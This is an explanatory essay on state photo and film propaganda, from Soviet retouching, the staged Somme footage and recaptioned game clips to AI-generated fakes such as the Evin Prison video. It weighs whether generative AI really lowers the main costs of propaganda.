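# How states manipulate photographs and film for propaganda, and what generative AI changes

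## What counts as state manipulation of images, and the question generative AI raises

Governments have staged, miscaptioned and doctored photographs for propaganda for more than a century. A photograph from April 1937 showed Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the Soviet secret police, walking beside Stalin along the Moscow–Volga Canal. The state executed Yezhov in 1940, and a retoucher replaced him in the photograph with canal water, according to NewseumED's *Photographic Lies in Stalin's Russia*. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, that had been altered to show her crying. Her expression in the original was neutral, according to The Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* (2026).

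Soviet retouchers altered photographs by hand. Since about 2022, anyone has been able to get much the same result from a generative model, an AI system that produces new images, video, sound or text from a prompt or a reference picture. Some researchers think this changes what a state can do with pictures, while others think it is a new tool for an old practice. Much of the disagreement is about which part of manipulating images was difficult to begin with.

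### Terms

Propaganda is communication, true or false, that a sponsor organises to move a public towards the sponsor's aims. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) use the word in a similar sense in *Generative Propaganda*, for which they interviewed 72 fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants in Taiwan and India. Following the French theorist Jacques Ellul, they define propaganda as content that aims to shape perceptions of people and events. One interviewee, a disinformation researcher in Taiwan, said that only some of the material he sees can be judged true or false.

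A state can mislead with real pictures and footage. Selective editing does this by choosing, cropping, cutting or ordering them. Recaptioning presents a real picture as showing another time, place or event. Both work because a photograph records little more than how a scene looked from one spot at one moment. Viewers have to rely on the caption, or guess, to know the date, the place, what happened a minute earlier and who stood outside the frame. Because recaptioning doesn't change the picture itself, a laboratory could examine the file closely and find nothing wrong with it.

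A case from June 2025 shows how little this takes. Accounts on X posted videos of people chanting "Death to Khamenei", Iran's supreme leader, and implied that they had filmed the chants in their own neighbourhoods. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, an investigation for the Toronto research group Citizen Lab, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) found that unrelated accounts had posted three of these videos five or six days earlier. Someone had cropped two of them, possibly to make the reuse harder to spot.

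Other methods change the picture itself. Retouching changes part of an existing photograph, by hand or by software, and a composite joins parts of several photographs into one. A picture or recording is AI-altered if a generative model has replaced part of a real one, and AI-generated if the model made all of it. The term "synthetic media" covers both. The White House photograph is AI-altered, and Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, places it in a wave of AI-edited imagery that month.

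A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The arrest picture qualifies because it shows Levy Armstrong crying, which she did not do. Daepp and colleagues found that researchers and journalists apply the word to everything from non-consensual images of people to all AI-generated content. They reserve it for portrayals that are both hostile and secretly synthetic. Fittarelli and colleagues use it for an AI-generated video of an explosion at a prison, which is not a deepfake under the definition given here because its subject is a building.

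People can alter a picture without deceiving anyone, and they can also deceive with an unaltered one. An Indian political consultant told Daepp and colleagues that his team had made an AI picture of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was not real, and that the message still got through. Many of the Indian creators in the study preferred obvious fakes because they carry less legal risk and do less harm to reputations. A count of deceptive deepfakes therefore misses much AI propaganda, while many of the pictures in a count of all AI images fool nobody.

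### The steps of a campaign

Every campaign built on pictures goes through much the same chain, though it can skip the second step:

1. Obtain or stage a picture. This takes access. A government can admit its own photographer to a front line, a prison or a summit and keep the others out, and it can order people to pose. Copying a stranger's video from social media takes almost nothing.
2. Alter or generate it. This used to take skill. Soviet retouchers scratched negatives by hand or laid one over another, as MIT's online material on deepfakes describes. Generative models take over most of this step.
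3. Caption it. The labour is slight, but the writer has to know the language and what the audience will find plausible. In Taiwan, slips in converting simplified to traditional Chinese characters have long given influence operations away.
4. Publish it. A ministry or a newspaper lends its name to the picture. An invented profile costs little, and gives nobody a reason to believe it.
5. Spread it. A government that controls the press at home gets this step almost free. Elsewhere it needs money, staff to run accounts, willing influencers, or journalists who pick the picture up by mistake.
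6. Survive exposure. Control of the press helps here too, since it keeps the earlier version out of print. A government without that control can deny, shrug (a White House official answered critics of the arrest picture with "The memes will continue"), or count on the picture having done its work before the correction arrives.

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, has a similar scheme. EEAS (2026) uses the term "kill chain" for the full sequence of events a successful attack requires, and looks for a countermeasure at each phase.

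On 23 June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, Israeli aircraft struck Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. Human Rights Watch put the strikes between 11:17 and 12:18 local time. At 12:05, an X account in a network of more than 50 posted an AI-generated video of a blast at the prison entrance as real footage. The first apparently genuine video of the damage that Fittarelli and colleagues found on X went up about a minute later. Several international news outlets republished the fake before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated. From 12:36, the network told Tehran's residents that the area was safe and that they should go and free the prisoners.

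One of those calls, with a second edited video attached, reached 46,000 views, but the others got virtually no engagement from real users, and no crowd came to the prison. The operators had reposted one another, pushed their material into discussion groups on X, tagged news organisations and perhaps paid for promotion. They had no trouble getting pictures, but they clearly succeeded in spreading one only once, when established newsrooms mistook it for news, and even that did not produce the uprising they wanted.

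### Who counts as the state

State involvement is plainest when an official account or ministry publishes under its own name, as the White House did with its picture. A covert network hides a government, or a contractor working for one, behind invented people and news sites. Supporters also make and share material because they like the cause, without any official asking them to. Material is state-linked if a government runs it, pays for it or has a demonstrable tie to it. What supporters produce unprompted is only pro-government, even if the government welcomes it.

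Monitors often cannot establish whether a state is behind the manipulation they record. Among roughly 3,000 channels that recurred most often in the foreign manipulation incidents that EEAS recorded in 2025, 2.5% were official state channels, 7% were state-controlled outlets, 4.5% were covert but linked to a state, and the remaining 86% were only "state-aligned". EEAS attributed 29% of its 540 incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and left 65% unattributed. In this data, "state-aligned" means that nobody has proved a tie to a state. The label probably covers both hired operators and sincere supporters, since EEAS found signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese infrastructure in the unattributed incidents. EEAS describes its sample as selective, and it focuses mainly on Russia and China.

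Explosive Media, a Tehran outlet, is hard to categorise. It makes AI-generated videos in the style of Lego films that mock Donald Trump, and it used to describe itself as "totally independent". When the BBC pressed its representative, he admitted that the Iranian government was a "customer" but, RTÉ reports, maintained that the outlet was editorially independent. RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, an analysis by the Canadian government's unit for tracking foreign information operations, reports that a man who strongly resembles one of the outlet's regular presenters had worked on the social media team of Saeed Jalili, the Supreme Leader's representative on Iran's national security council. It also reports that Jalili's own Telegram account had sent followers to the outlet. The representative's admission is enough to call Explosive Media state-linked, but it does not establish whether anyone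 ordered particular videos, or who did.

The evidence in the Evin case is circumstantial. Fittarelli and colleagues think an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, most likely ran the network. They consider the United States less likely but still a substantial possibility, and any other government unlikely, but say they cannot attribute the network conclusively. Their main argument is timing. The fake video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, while the bombing was still under way, which suggests that its makers knew about the attack in advance. The accounts were also active during roughly Middle Eastern office hours. The investigators concede that a professional team could conceivably have made the video quickly without advance knowledge. As video models improve and fakes take less time to make, a fake's quick appearance becomes weaker evidence that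 its makers knew of an attack beforehand.

Practical obstacles also make it hard to identify who is responsible. Platforms hold the registration data that would identify an operator, and outside researchers mostly cannot get it. When a ministry hires a contractor, the operator works for a company rather than the state. Governments also promote material they did not make. Russian state media accounts, for example, helped to promote the first Lego-style video within twelve hours of its release. Some political fakes are made by people with no political aim. A specialist in debunking AI videos told Huamani that most of the fabricated clips of American immigration raids circulating in early 2026 probably came from accounts seeking clicks.

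### Two hypotheses

According to the cost hypothesis, synthetic media makes production so cheap that campaigns change in size and in kind. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests AI models against material from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources, says that operations used to need large budgets and many staff because people had to make the content by hand, whereas models can now produce it in dozens of languages at marginal cost. Cheaper production also lets operators try many versions of a picture, keep the ones that catch on, and respond to an event while it is still happening. They can also stop recycling old photographs, which *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) counts as a gain in secrecy because recycled pictures help investigators find an operation. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates such campaigns, makes the strongest claim, that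 influence operations are moving from occasional bursts of propaganda to persistent systems in which groups of AI agents maintain stable identities and work towards a shared goal.

According to the older-methods hypothesis, generative tools mainly amplify what propagandists already did, because making pictures was never the main constraint. Its best-known statement is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, in which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a catalogue of AI uses in the 2024 elections and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. Half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones were cheap to reproduce without it. Kapoor and Narayanan see distribution as the main constraint. Motyl and Gurley, in *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, add that many of that year's most consequential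 images showed real events.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) place the difficulty later still, in persuasion, because people who have seen a message mostly do not change their minds. One experiment they cite showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found minimal effects. This is good evidence about advertising in a competitive election, but weaker evidence about a war, where people want news urgently and cannot check it, or about a country whose government owns the broadcasters. Simon and Altay confine their argument to democracies. *InfoOps Bench* points to experiments in which AI-generated content did shift attitudes. Research on the persuasive effect of pictures in particular was very limited in 2025, according to *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*.

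Some arithmetic shows what the two camps disagree about. Suppose pictures make up a tenth of a campaign's cost, and accounts, influencers and airtime make up the rest. Free pictures would then stretch the same budget by about 11%. If pictures make up four-fifths of the cost, free pictures stretch it fivefold. (This leaves out any gain from new kinds of picture, which the cost hypothesis also predicts.)

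Daepp and colleagues don't fully accept either account. They found that fear of prosecution and of a ruined reputation held back hostile deepfakes in India more than any technical limit did. But those fears restrain people who have a reputation to lose. An anonymous network working from abroad can abandon its accounts and start again, so it can use AI to translate, move from text to video and avoid detection with few social consequences. If they are right, generative AI should help covert state networks more than it helps domestic campaigners.

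The cost hypothesis would gain support if small teams reached audiences that once took a broadcaster, or if campaigns ran in more languages and for longer with the same staff and their audiences grew along with their output. It would also gain support if fabricated pictures started to displace staged and recaptioned ones. Under the older-methods hypothesis, output would rise while audiences stayed flat, and operators would keep using recycled footage alongside the new tools. The successful fakes would be ones an ordinary editor could have made, spread by the same outlets and officials as before.

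The evidence so far is mixed. EEAS counted 147 incidents involving AI in 2025, up from 41 the year before, but judged that much of the AI-generated material was of low quality and drew little engagement from real users. This fits the older-methods hypothesis, which predicts growth in output without growth in audience. Explosive Media fits it less well. The outlet has fewer than ten employees, according to Small Wars Journal, yet RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million people watched its videos in March 2026, with under 5% of the views coming from Russia or Iran. Its earlier videos, which were in Farsi and had human presenters, drew little attention. However, it switched to English and to AI animation on the same day, in the first weeks of a war between Iran and the United States, so the effect of AI on its viewing figures can't be separated from the effects of the language and the war.

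## Misleading with real footage: staging, cutting and false captions

People can mislead with film at four points without altering a frame. They can stage a scene before the camera runs. The cameraman chooses where to stand, and so what to leave out. The editor selects and orders the shots, and the publisher writes the caption. Writing a false caption takes about a minute, far less effort than staging a battle with soldiers and a trench.

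### A staged minute in a real film

On 1 July 1916 the British army attacked the German lines along the Somme in northern France, and more than 19,000 of its soldiers died that day. *The Battle of the Somme*, a film of the preparations, the attack and the aftermath, opened in 34 London cinemas on 21 August, while the battle continued. The government approved the film but did not produce it, according to the National Archives' *The Battle of the Somme*. It also controlled the film-makers' access. According to Nicholas Hiley's entry in 1914-1918-online, an encyclopaedia of the war, the government effectively sold the film rights to the Western Front to a few newsreel companies, then allowed them two cameramen for the entire British line. In peacetime, a single company would have sent a dozen to a horse race like the Derby.

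The two men, Geoffrey Malins and John McDowell, returned to London on 10 July with two and a quarter hours of negative. They had filmed a huge mine exploding under the German lines, but had no good shot of infantry leaving the trenches. Malins had filmed the attack from too far away, and McDowell's footage was apparently unusable. The producer, Charles Urban, wanted the attack as the film's climax, so Malins seems to have gone back to France and filmed soldiers climbing out of a trench at a mortar school behind the lines, where a few fell as if shot. The staged scenes last little more than a minute in a film of well over an hour.

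Audiences remembered that minute most. *The Somme Film* (Peacock, 2020; first printed in 1985) quotes a Manchester newspaper on viewers who cheered as the men went over the top and fell silent when a body slid back into the trench. The magazine *The Sphere* printed a conversation supposedly overheard on the London Underground. One passenger asks whether the pictures are faked, and the other says they can't be, because "you see 'em fall", referring to the part that Malins had staged.

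Estimates of the film's audience differ by a factor of two. Trott's BBC article *Viewpoint* puts sales at around 20 million tickets in the first six weeks, in a country of about 46 million people. Hiley's entry gives a probable audience of more than 10 million in the first six weeks of general release, in 2,000 cinemas. Britons were buying about 20 million cinema tickets a week at the time, so this film accounted for one ticket in six by the higher estimate and about one in twelve by the lower.

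The choice of what to film and what to keep shaped the picture of the battle more than the staging did. McDowell could film captured German trenches near Fricourt and Mametz because the division he accompanied had taken them. Malins was further north, where the attack failed, and had no captured trenches to film. Their footage would have exaggerated the day's success even if nobody had intended it to. The War Office then censored much of the material. General Rawlinson, whose army did most of the fighting, remarked that the version he saw "cut out many of the horrors in dead and wounded". A good deal remained, though, and *Battle of the Somme*, Hiley's review of the restored film, counts some thirteen minutes of dead and wounded.

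The staging took decades to become common knowledge. Hundreds of officer cadets saw the film in 1916, and Peacock thinks some of them must have noticed that something was wrong, but wartime censorship would have kept their doubts out of print. In May 1922 a group of senior soldiers watched the film and condemned the attack sequence. In 1978 the film historian Kevin Brownlow identified an eyewitness to the filming at the mortar school. There is also evidence in the scene itself. The men carry too little equipment, and Somme100 FILM's *Sounding the Somme* (2016) points to the dubious behaviour of the casualties. Peacock also argues that Malins, the only cameraman on that part of the front, could hardly have been behind the infantry as they climbed out, because ten minutes earlier he had filmed the mine from a spot ahead of the British line.

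Exposure did little harm to the film's reputation. UNESCO added it to its Memory of the World register in 2005, and the UK National Commission for UNESCO credits it with starting a debate about the ethics of "factual" film. Hiley calls it a fundamentally honest record and thinks that, with only two cameramen, some staging was virtually unavoidable. According to Somme100 FILM, researchers believe the scene was meant to illustrate an attack, not to deceive. This is a fair defence of the film but a weaker one of Malins, whose memoir, according to Peacock, gave the impression that he had filmed the scene on the day.

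The Germans answered in January 1917 with *With Our Heroes on the Somme*, which relied on re-enactments at training grounds, and audiences were unenthusiastic. One explanation is that real footage makes the staged scenes around it more credible, and the German film had too little of it. But Malins's last war film, from June 1917, also drew smaller crowds than in 1916, so people may have tired of war films.

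Trott says most viewers came away more convinced that they should support the troops. Nobody polled the public in 1916, so it is hard to know how many already thought so.

### A camp as a film set

In 1944 the SS used an entire town for staged footage, a far larger set than the training trench Malins had borrowed for a few days. Theresienstadt, in occupied Czechoslovakia, was a ghetto and concentration camp for Jews, many of whom were later sent to death camps. To prepare it for a Red Cross visit that June, the SS had prisoners paint buildings and plant flowers, and deported others to make the place look less crowded. After the visit, the SS filmed the improved camp.

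Hans Günther, who ran the SS office in Prague that organised the deportation of Czech Jews, ordered the film. He and Karl Rahm, the camp commandant, supervised its production. They forced a prisoner, Kurt Gerron, to direct it. Gerron had been a successful actor and cabaret performer in Germany before the Nazis barred him from working. A Prague newsreel company, Aktualita, supplied the cameramen and the editor. The budget of 35,000 Reichsmarks was enough for a film of about 90 minutes because the SS did not have to pay for the set or the cast.

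Everything the film showed was physically there, but it left out the hunger, the overcrowding and the trains. The surviving fragments show prisoners watching a football match, listening to a concert and working in gardens. In the autumn, after filming, the SS deported about 18,000 people from Theresienstadt to Auschwitz, many of whom had appeared in the film. The SS murdered Gerron, the director, and his wife there, and the newsreel company finished the film without him.

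The SS propaganda film about the Theresienstadt camp was ready on 28 March 1945, about six weeks before Germany surrendered. The SS showed it privately four times, to audiences that included Red Cross representatives, and never released it. Liberation exposed conditions in the camp before the film could mislead anyone outside those screenings. The film disappeared after the war, and only about twenty minutes of it have been found. One of the cameramen, Čeněk Zahradníček, had to give up his profession in 1948 because he had worked on it, and he spent the rest of his career in an archive.

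The SS had complete control over the film's production but hardly any audience for it, which supports the older-methods hypothesis that making pictures is seldom the main constraint. But the film was late. A version finished in the summer of 1944, when Germany still had neutral governments to reassure, might have found more viewers. If so, slow production did limit the SS, and generative models can make production faster.

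### What the neighbouring shot does to a face

Editors can change what a shot means by changing what comes before and after it. The standard demonstration comes from the Soviet filmmaker Lev Kuleshov, who is supposed to have alternated a shot of the actor Ivan Mozzhukhin's expressionless face with shots of a bowl of soup, a dead woman in a coffin and a little girl playing. Viewers reportedly saw hunger, grief and happiness in the same shot of his face. Film textbooks call this the Kuleshov effect. But Baranowski and Hecht (2017) point out in *The Auditory Kuleshov Effect* that the footage is lost and the reports of the experiment conflict. In some versions, Mozzhukhin looks at a beautiful woman on a couch.

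The first published attempt to repeat Kuleshov's experiment failed. In 1992 Stephen Prince and Wayne Hensley showed a professionally made version to 137 students, and most saw no emotion in the actor's face at all. But each student judged only one sequence, so random differences between students could easily have hidden a modest effect.

Barratt, Rédei and colleagues (2016), in *Does the Kuleshov Effect Really Exist?*, used fewer people and many more sequences, showing 24 to each of 36 participants. Each sequence opened with a neutral face looking off to one side, cut to what the person seemed to be looking at, and returned to the same face. The faces were photographs, with a slow zoom to make them look filmed. The scenes in between represented happiness, sadness, hunger, fear or desire, and a control condition had no emotional scene. Participants rated how positive or negative and how calm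 or excited the person felt, then picked an emotion from a list, while a device tracked their eye movements.

In each condition, participants tended to choose the matching emotion more often than any other. Their ratings also moved in the expected directions, but Baranowski and Hecht note that the shifts were statistically significant only for sadness and desire. Eye movements did not differ between emotions in the way the researchers had expected. Barratt and colleagues cautiously conclude that "some sort of Kuleshov effect" exists.

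Later experiments agree that the effect exists but disagree on which emotions produce it. Calbi, Heimann and colleagues (2017), in *How Context Influences Our Perception of Emotional Faces*, showed 28 Italians film scenes instead of stills. Frightening scenes changed how viewers rated a neutral face, but happy scenes did not. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reexamining the Kuleshov effect*, used methods closer to real filmmaking. A professional director guided the shooting, and the background behind each face matched the scene the person was supposed to be watching. They found an effect for both fear and happiness among 59 viewers.

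Much of the Kuleshov effect seems to depend on viewers believing that the person is looking at the thing in the next shot. Szaszkó and Loebus (2026), in *Context shapes evaluation of emotional valence, not emotional categorization*, removed that impression by having actors face the camera, never cutting back to a reaction, and making the 32 participants rate the context picture before they saw the face. On a seven-point scale from negative to positive, participants rated a neutral face 3.87 on average after an unpleasant picture and 3.98 after a pleasant one. The emotion they named did not change. People may also have to learn to connect shots. Ildirar and Ewing (2018), in *Revisiting the Kuleshov effect with first time viewers*, compared first-time and experienced film viewers and found the effect in the experienced group, explicitly only for sadness.

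Music also changes how viewers read faces. Baranowski and Hecht asked 30 students to rate how happy actors looked, on a scale from 0 to 5, in clips with different soundtracks. The average was 1.19 with sad music and 1.74 with happy music. The actor's expression mattered more, with a neutral face averaging 0.96 and a smiling one 2.35. An editor therefore gains most from a face that shows little emotion, such as that of a politician waiting to speak or a soldier listening to a speech.

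None of these experiments measured whether a cut changes anyone's opinion of a person or a war. They do show that viewers fill the gap between two shots with an explanation of their own. Kuleshov made use of this in another technique, "creative geography", in which an editor joins shots from different places so that they look like one place. A missile launch followed by a burning building implies a hit, and nobody has to say that the missile struck that building. (White House montages of air strikes lean on the same habit.)

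### Turning the enemy's film around

Editors can also change the message of footage that someone else shot. In the 1920s the Soviet director Esfir Shub re-edited old newsreels, including film of the tsar's court, to make a case against the people in them. Governments on both sides of the Second World War used the same method on enemy film.

The best-known American example is *Why We Fight*, seven films that the War Department produced between 1942 and 1945. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wanted recruits to understand why their country was at war, and the job went to Frank Capra, a Hollywood director. Capra took much of his material from enemy footage, including *Triumph of the Will*, the film Hitler had commissioned from Leni Riefenstahl about the 1934 Nazi Party congress in Nuremberg. More than 700,000 supporters attended, and Riefenstahl filmed their columns to make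 the party look united and unstoppable.

Capra wanted his viewers to find Riefenstahl's marching columns frightening. In *Prelude to War*, the first film in the series, an American narrator talks over pictures of German, Italian and Japanese crowds and contrasts their regimented lives with life in the United States. The marching men appear as Riefenstahl shot them, but the narration, the surrounding shots and the audience are different. German viewers could identify with the marchers, while American recruits saw the people they were about to fight.

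The seven films were expensive to make. They run for 417 minutes in all, and the Army needed a large stock of foreign film, experienced editors, writers, composers and animators. Distribution was easier because the Army could order soldiers to watch. President Roosevelt wanted the public to see the films too, and *Prelude to War* reached American cinemas in May 1943.

The Army openly put its name to the series. Nazi footage helped make the argument because recruits could hardly dismiss it as an American invention. The films were less open about where individual shots came from. *The Battle of Russia* mixes scenes from Soviet feature films with newsreel, and a viewer who didn't know the features had no reliable way to tell them apart.

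The Army also tested whether the films worked, by having psychologists under Carl Hovland compare recruits who had seen them with recruits who had not. The viewers knew more about the events of the war and had changed some specific opinions, but they were hardly more willing to fight. This unusually direct evidence supports the view that persuading people with propaganda is harder than producing it. However, the recruits were already in uniform during a popular war, which limited how much the films could change their minds.

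The British editor Charles Ridley recut *Triumph of the Will*, running its marching soldiers forwards and backwards so that they appeared to dance to "The Lambeth Walk", a popular song. He needed only an editing bench and a print of the original. Audiences in 1942 understood that the Nazis had not danced. His film resembles the obviously fake AI videos that now mock politicians.

### Old pictures, new captions

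Recaptioning doesn't even require editing. On 14 November 2017 the Russian Defence Ministry posted several grainy aerial pictures on its social media accounts. It called them irrefutable proof that the United States was protecting Islamic State fighters, and said they showed a convoy leaving Abu Kamal, a Syrian town near the border with Iraq, five days earlier.

One of the pictures came from a promotional video for *AC-130 Gunship Simulator*, a mobile game in which the player fires on targets from the air. Others came from footage the Iraqi military had released in 2016 of its own strikes near Fallujah. Social media users and open-source investigators, including Bellingcat and the Conflict Intelligence Team, found the originals within hours and put them beside the ministry's versions. They did not need forensic software because both sources were public and the frames matched.

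The ministry deleted the pictures, blamed a civilian employee for attaching the wrong ones and published others, but it did not withdraw the accusation. The employee may well have made a mistake, but a ministry with its own aircraft and drones over Syria had published an image from a phone game as evidence against another government, apparently without anyone checking it. The forgery cost Russia almost nothing to make, and its exposure brought some ridicule, mostly abroad.

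A still from a video game stretches the definition of recaptioning, because no camera recorded the scene, but the method is the same as when Iranian outlets recycle old war footage. Military simulators suit this particularly well because they imitate gun cameras and targeting screens, which produce blurry, colourless pictures even in real combat. Players also upload the results, so anyone can copy them.

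On 24 February 2022, the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a story spread that one Ukrainian pilot in a MiG-29 fighter, nicknamed the Ghost of Kyiv, had shot down six Russian aircraft over the city. A clip filmed from the ground soon circulated that seemed to show him destroying another jet. It came from *Digital Combat Simulator*, a flight simulator for home computers. The player who made it had posted it as a tribute and said in the description that it was game footage. The people who copied it left that out, and fact-checkers soon traced the clip to the game.

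The Armed Forces of Ukraine and the Security Service of Ukraine both spread the legend of the Ghost of Kyiv. This does not establish that either of them posted the game clip. A private player with no known tie to the government made it, so in origin it was pro-government but not state-linked. Petro Poroshenko, a former president who was by then an opposition leader in parliament, also shared a real photograph of a pilot in a cockpit and presented him as the Ghost, but the picture dated from 2019.

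About two months later the Ukrainian Air Force acknowledged that the Ghost was a legend and said he stood for all the pilots defending the capital. By then the story had raised morale in the weeks when many people expected Kyiv to fall. The 40th Tactical Aviation Brigade, which flies MiG-29s from a base near the city, now has "Ghost of Kyiv" in its name. Many people seem not to have minded much whether their hero existed, but Russia's ministry had needed genuine evidence because it was trying to accuse an enemy of a specific act.

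### What a generative model can replace

Generative models come closer to replacing staging than to replacing any other method here. Urban sent a cameraman back to France for a missing minute of film, but a video model could now generate infantry leaving a trench from a written prompt. A government that wants pictures of contented prisoners no longer needs a newsreel crew, a painted camp or a captive director. But a scene staged in a real place matches maps and satellite images, and it shows people whose families can recognise them. Governments with access to a place still have a reason to stage scenes there, as Russian soldiers did with flag-raisings in Ukraine.

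Generative models also reduce the need for suggestive cutting. Kuleshov's trick makes a face appear to express something when the editor cannot change the face itself. The White House was able to change the face in its picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong. If Baranowski and Hecht's results carry over from actors in a laboratory to news photographs, changing the face is also the stronger technique. Capra's method is harder to replace, because he used the Nazis' own film as evidence against them, and film of an invented rally would not be evidence.

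Generative AI can make false captions harder to expose, though it can hardly make them cheaper, since they already cost almost nothing. The Russian ministry's pictures and the Ghost of Kyiv clip were both exposed because the originals were online, and a newly generated picture has no original for an investigator to find. An old clip has a different advantage, because it shows a real explosion and real people running from it, and software that looks for traces of AI will correctly report none.

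## Retouching photographs, from the darkroom to Photoshop

Retouching was ordinary studio work long before governments used it against their enemies. For *Retouching Revealed* (2014), Lee Ann Daffner, a conservator at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, examined 341 photographs taken between 1909 and 1949. She found pencil, ink or wash added to the surface of 51% of the prints, and part of the surface scraped or cut away on 18%. Retouchers usually wanted to hide a flaw or adjust the composition. In a 1927 picture of Moscow's lights, for example, the Soviet photographer Roman Karmen outlined the word "Lenin" in pencil to bring it into focus. Removing a person required much the same tools but more extensive retouching.

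### Removing something in a darkroom

In Apenas Imagens' *How to make things disappear in analog photography*, a photographer repeats the old process on a picture of a boy at a motocross race. A distant umbrella seemed to hang over the boy's head, and the photographer removed it in seven steps:

1. Make a print. The photographer chose 18 by 24 centimetres, which is large enough to work on by hand.
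2. Scrape the object away. The photographer drew a blade gently over the wet print until the umbrella was gone and the paper was white. Without this step, the light grey paint of the sky would have struggled to cover a dark umbrella.
3. Mask what should stay. A thin adhesive film, cut along the outlines next to the scraped patch, keeps paint off the rest of the picture.
4. Paint in the background. Here it was a plain sky, so a single mixture of black and white acrylic was enough. The paint darkens as it dries, so the mixture has to start out too light.
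5. Soften the edges with an airbrush, which sprays a fine mist of paint and blends the patch into the real sky.
6. Photograph the print. The paint still shows at this stage because its gloss and texture differ from those of the paper. With a lamp on each side at 45 degrees, the glare disappears, and black-and-white film does not register the slight difference in colour.
7. Print the new negative. The finished print has one smooth surface, with no paint on it.

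Each round of copying loses some contrast and fine detail. A larger second negative makes up for part of the loss, and few people would notice the rest without the original beside it. Retouchers could also work directly on the negative, but Daffner points out that this was much riskier. A retoucher who spoiled a print could make another, but could not restore detail scraped off a negative.

An umbrella against the sky is among the easiest things to retouch. Removing a man from a group is harder because he hides part of his neighbours, and the retoucher has to invent whatever was behind him. After the Soviet state executed Avel Enukidze, a senior official, retouchers removed him from a photograph with Uzbek party leaders and had to re-create another man's suit, according to a Hoover Institution review. Retouchers could avoid inventing anything by cutting out the remaining figures and moving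 them closer together. *Virtual Reality* (Waschik, 2010), a study of Soviet picture censorship, describes how the press did this to the leaders who gathered on Lenin's mausoleum for Stalin's funeral in 1953. The press closed the gaps so that everyone fitted into the frame, and moved some of the men to match their rank.

### The same steps in software

Adobe began selling Photoshop, the best-known picture editor, in 1990. Most of its basic tools are based on darkroom techniques. Cloning copies one patch of a picture over another, so an editor can cover an umbrella with sky copied from the photograph instead of matching the sky with paint. Layers replace scissors and paste by putting each element on its own transparent sheet, so the editor can move, enlarge or delete it without changing the others.

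A digital mask does the work of the adhesive film and the airbrush together. It gives every point on a layer an opacity, α, between 0 and 1, and the program calculates the brightness of the finished picture at that point as:

α × (brightness of the upper layer) + (1 − α) × (brightness of the layer below)

Suppose a dark coat with a brightness of 40 is pasted over a sky with a brightness of 200, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 255. The resulting brightness is 40 where the coat's opacity, α, is 1, 120 where α is 0.5, and 200 where α is 0. If α falls gradually across the edge of the coat, the coat fades into the sky and the cut doesn't show.

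Cropping works the same way in Photoshop as it did in the darkroom. Warping stretches or squeezes part of a picture, for example to narrow a face. Darkroom workers could do this only crudely, by tilting or bending the paper under the enlarger.

Digital copies lose no detail, and an editor can undo a mistake. Unlike paint, cloning repeats the same details exactly, so a sharp-eyed viewer or a detection program can find the repeats. Digital retouching is still much faster than darkroom work. The motocross photographer removed the umbrella in Photoshop first to see whether the darkroom version would be worth the trouble.

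### What David King found

David King, a British designer and magazine art editor, visited Moscow in February 1970 and asked about Leon Trotsky in its museums. Trotsky had led the revolution alongside Lenin and founded the Red Army, but officials could not find one picture of him. King looked through an archive's boxes for the letter T and found Tolstoy and Turgenev but no Trotsky, according to a passage in Index on Censorship's *The Commissar Vanishes* (2017). He spent the following decades collecting originals. He found many in the cellars of second-hand bookshops in the West, in forgotten publications that the Communist International had shipped abroad in the 1920s. He published the originals beside the altered versions in his book *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997).

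One of the best-known retouched photographs shows Lenin speaking outside the Bolshoi Theatre in Moscow on 5 May 1920, to soldiers about to leave for the war with Poland. In the original, Trotsky and Lev Kamenev, another leading Bolshevik, stand on the steps beside Lenin's wooden platform, but they are missing from the altered version. Stalin expelled Trotsky from the country in 1929 and sent an agent to kill him in 1940. The state executed Kamenev in 1936. NewseumED describes the picture as one of the earliest examples of Stalinist retouching.

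Waschik traced how Soviet publishers used the photograph, and his dates do not fit that description. A magazine printed it in 1923 with both men in it. In 1934 a state publisher replaced it with a black-and-white reproduction of a painting by Isaak Brodsky, which readers could easily have mistaken for a photograph. Brodsky left out Trotsky and Kamenev, turned the scattered crowd towards Lenin, added flags, and gave Lenin a sweeping gesture that appears in none of the photographs. In 1970 editors printed only the left half of the original, though they gave the dimensions of the whole. The version with empty steps comes from a 1974 album, published 21 years after Stalin died. In 1990 the editors who had printed the left half published the whole photograph unaltered.

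For most of that time the censors did not need to retouch this photograph, because they could leave it unprinted. In the early 1930s the Politburo, the party's top committee, ordered a book of every surviving photograph of Lenin for the tenth anniversary of his death. The publishers could not settle who was allowed to appear beside him, and the book never came out.

The removal of Nikolai Yezhov from the canal photograph was quicker and, to judge by the result, more skilful. Yezhov had been head of the secret police and commissar of water transport. The picture dates from 22 April 1937, according to Cal State LA, and shows him at the end of a row with Kliment Voroshilov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Stalin. Because he stood at the end, the retoucher had to rebuild little of anyone else. Water is harder to paint than a clear sky, but New Zealand Geographic's *Time machine* finds "barely a ripple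 out of place".

Some photographs were retouched several times. Glacial Errata (2025) reproduces a sequence from King's book that begins with a photograph of Stalin and four party officials in Leningrad in 1926. Nikolai Komarov is missing from the version in a 1936 album, Nikolai Antipov from the one in a 1940 history, and Nikolai Shvernik from the one in a 1949 biography. An oil painting based on the photograph shows Stalin alone. It is not clear why Shvernik was removed, since he had not fallen from favour.

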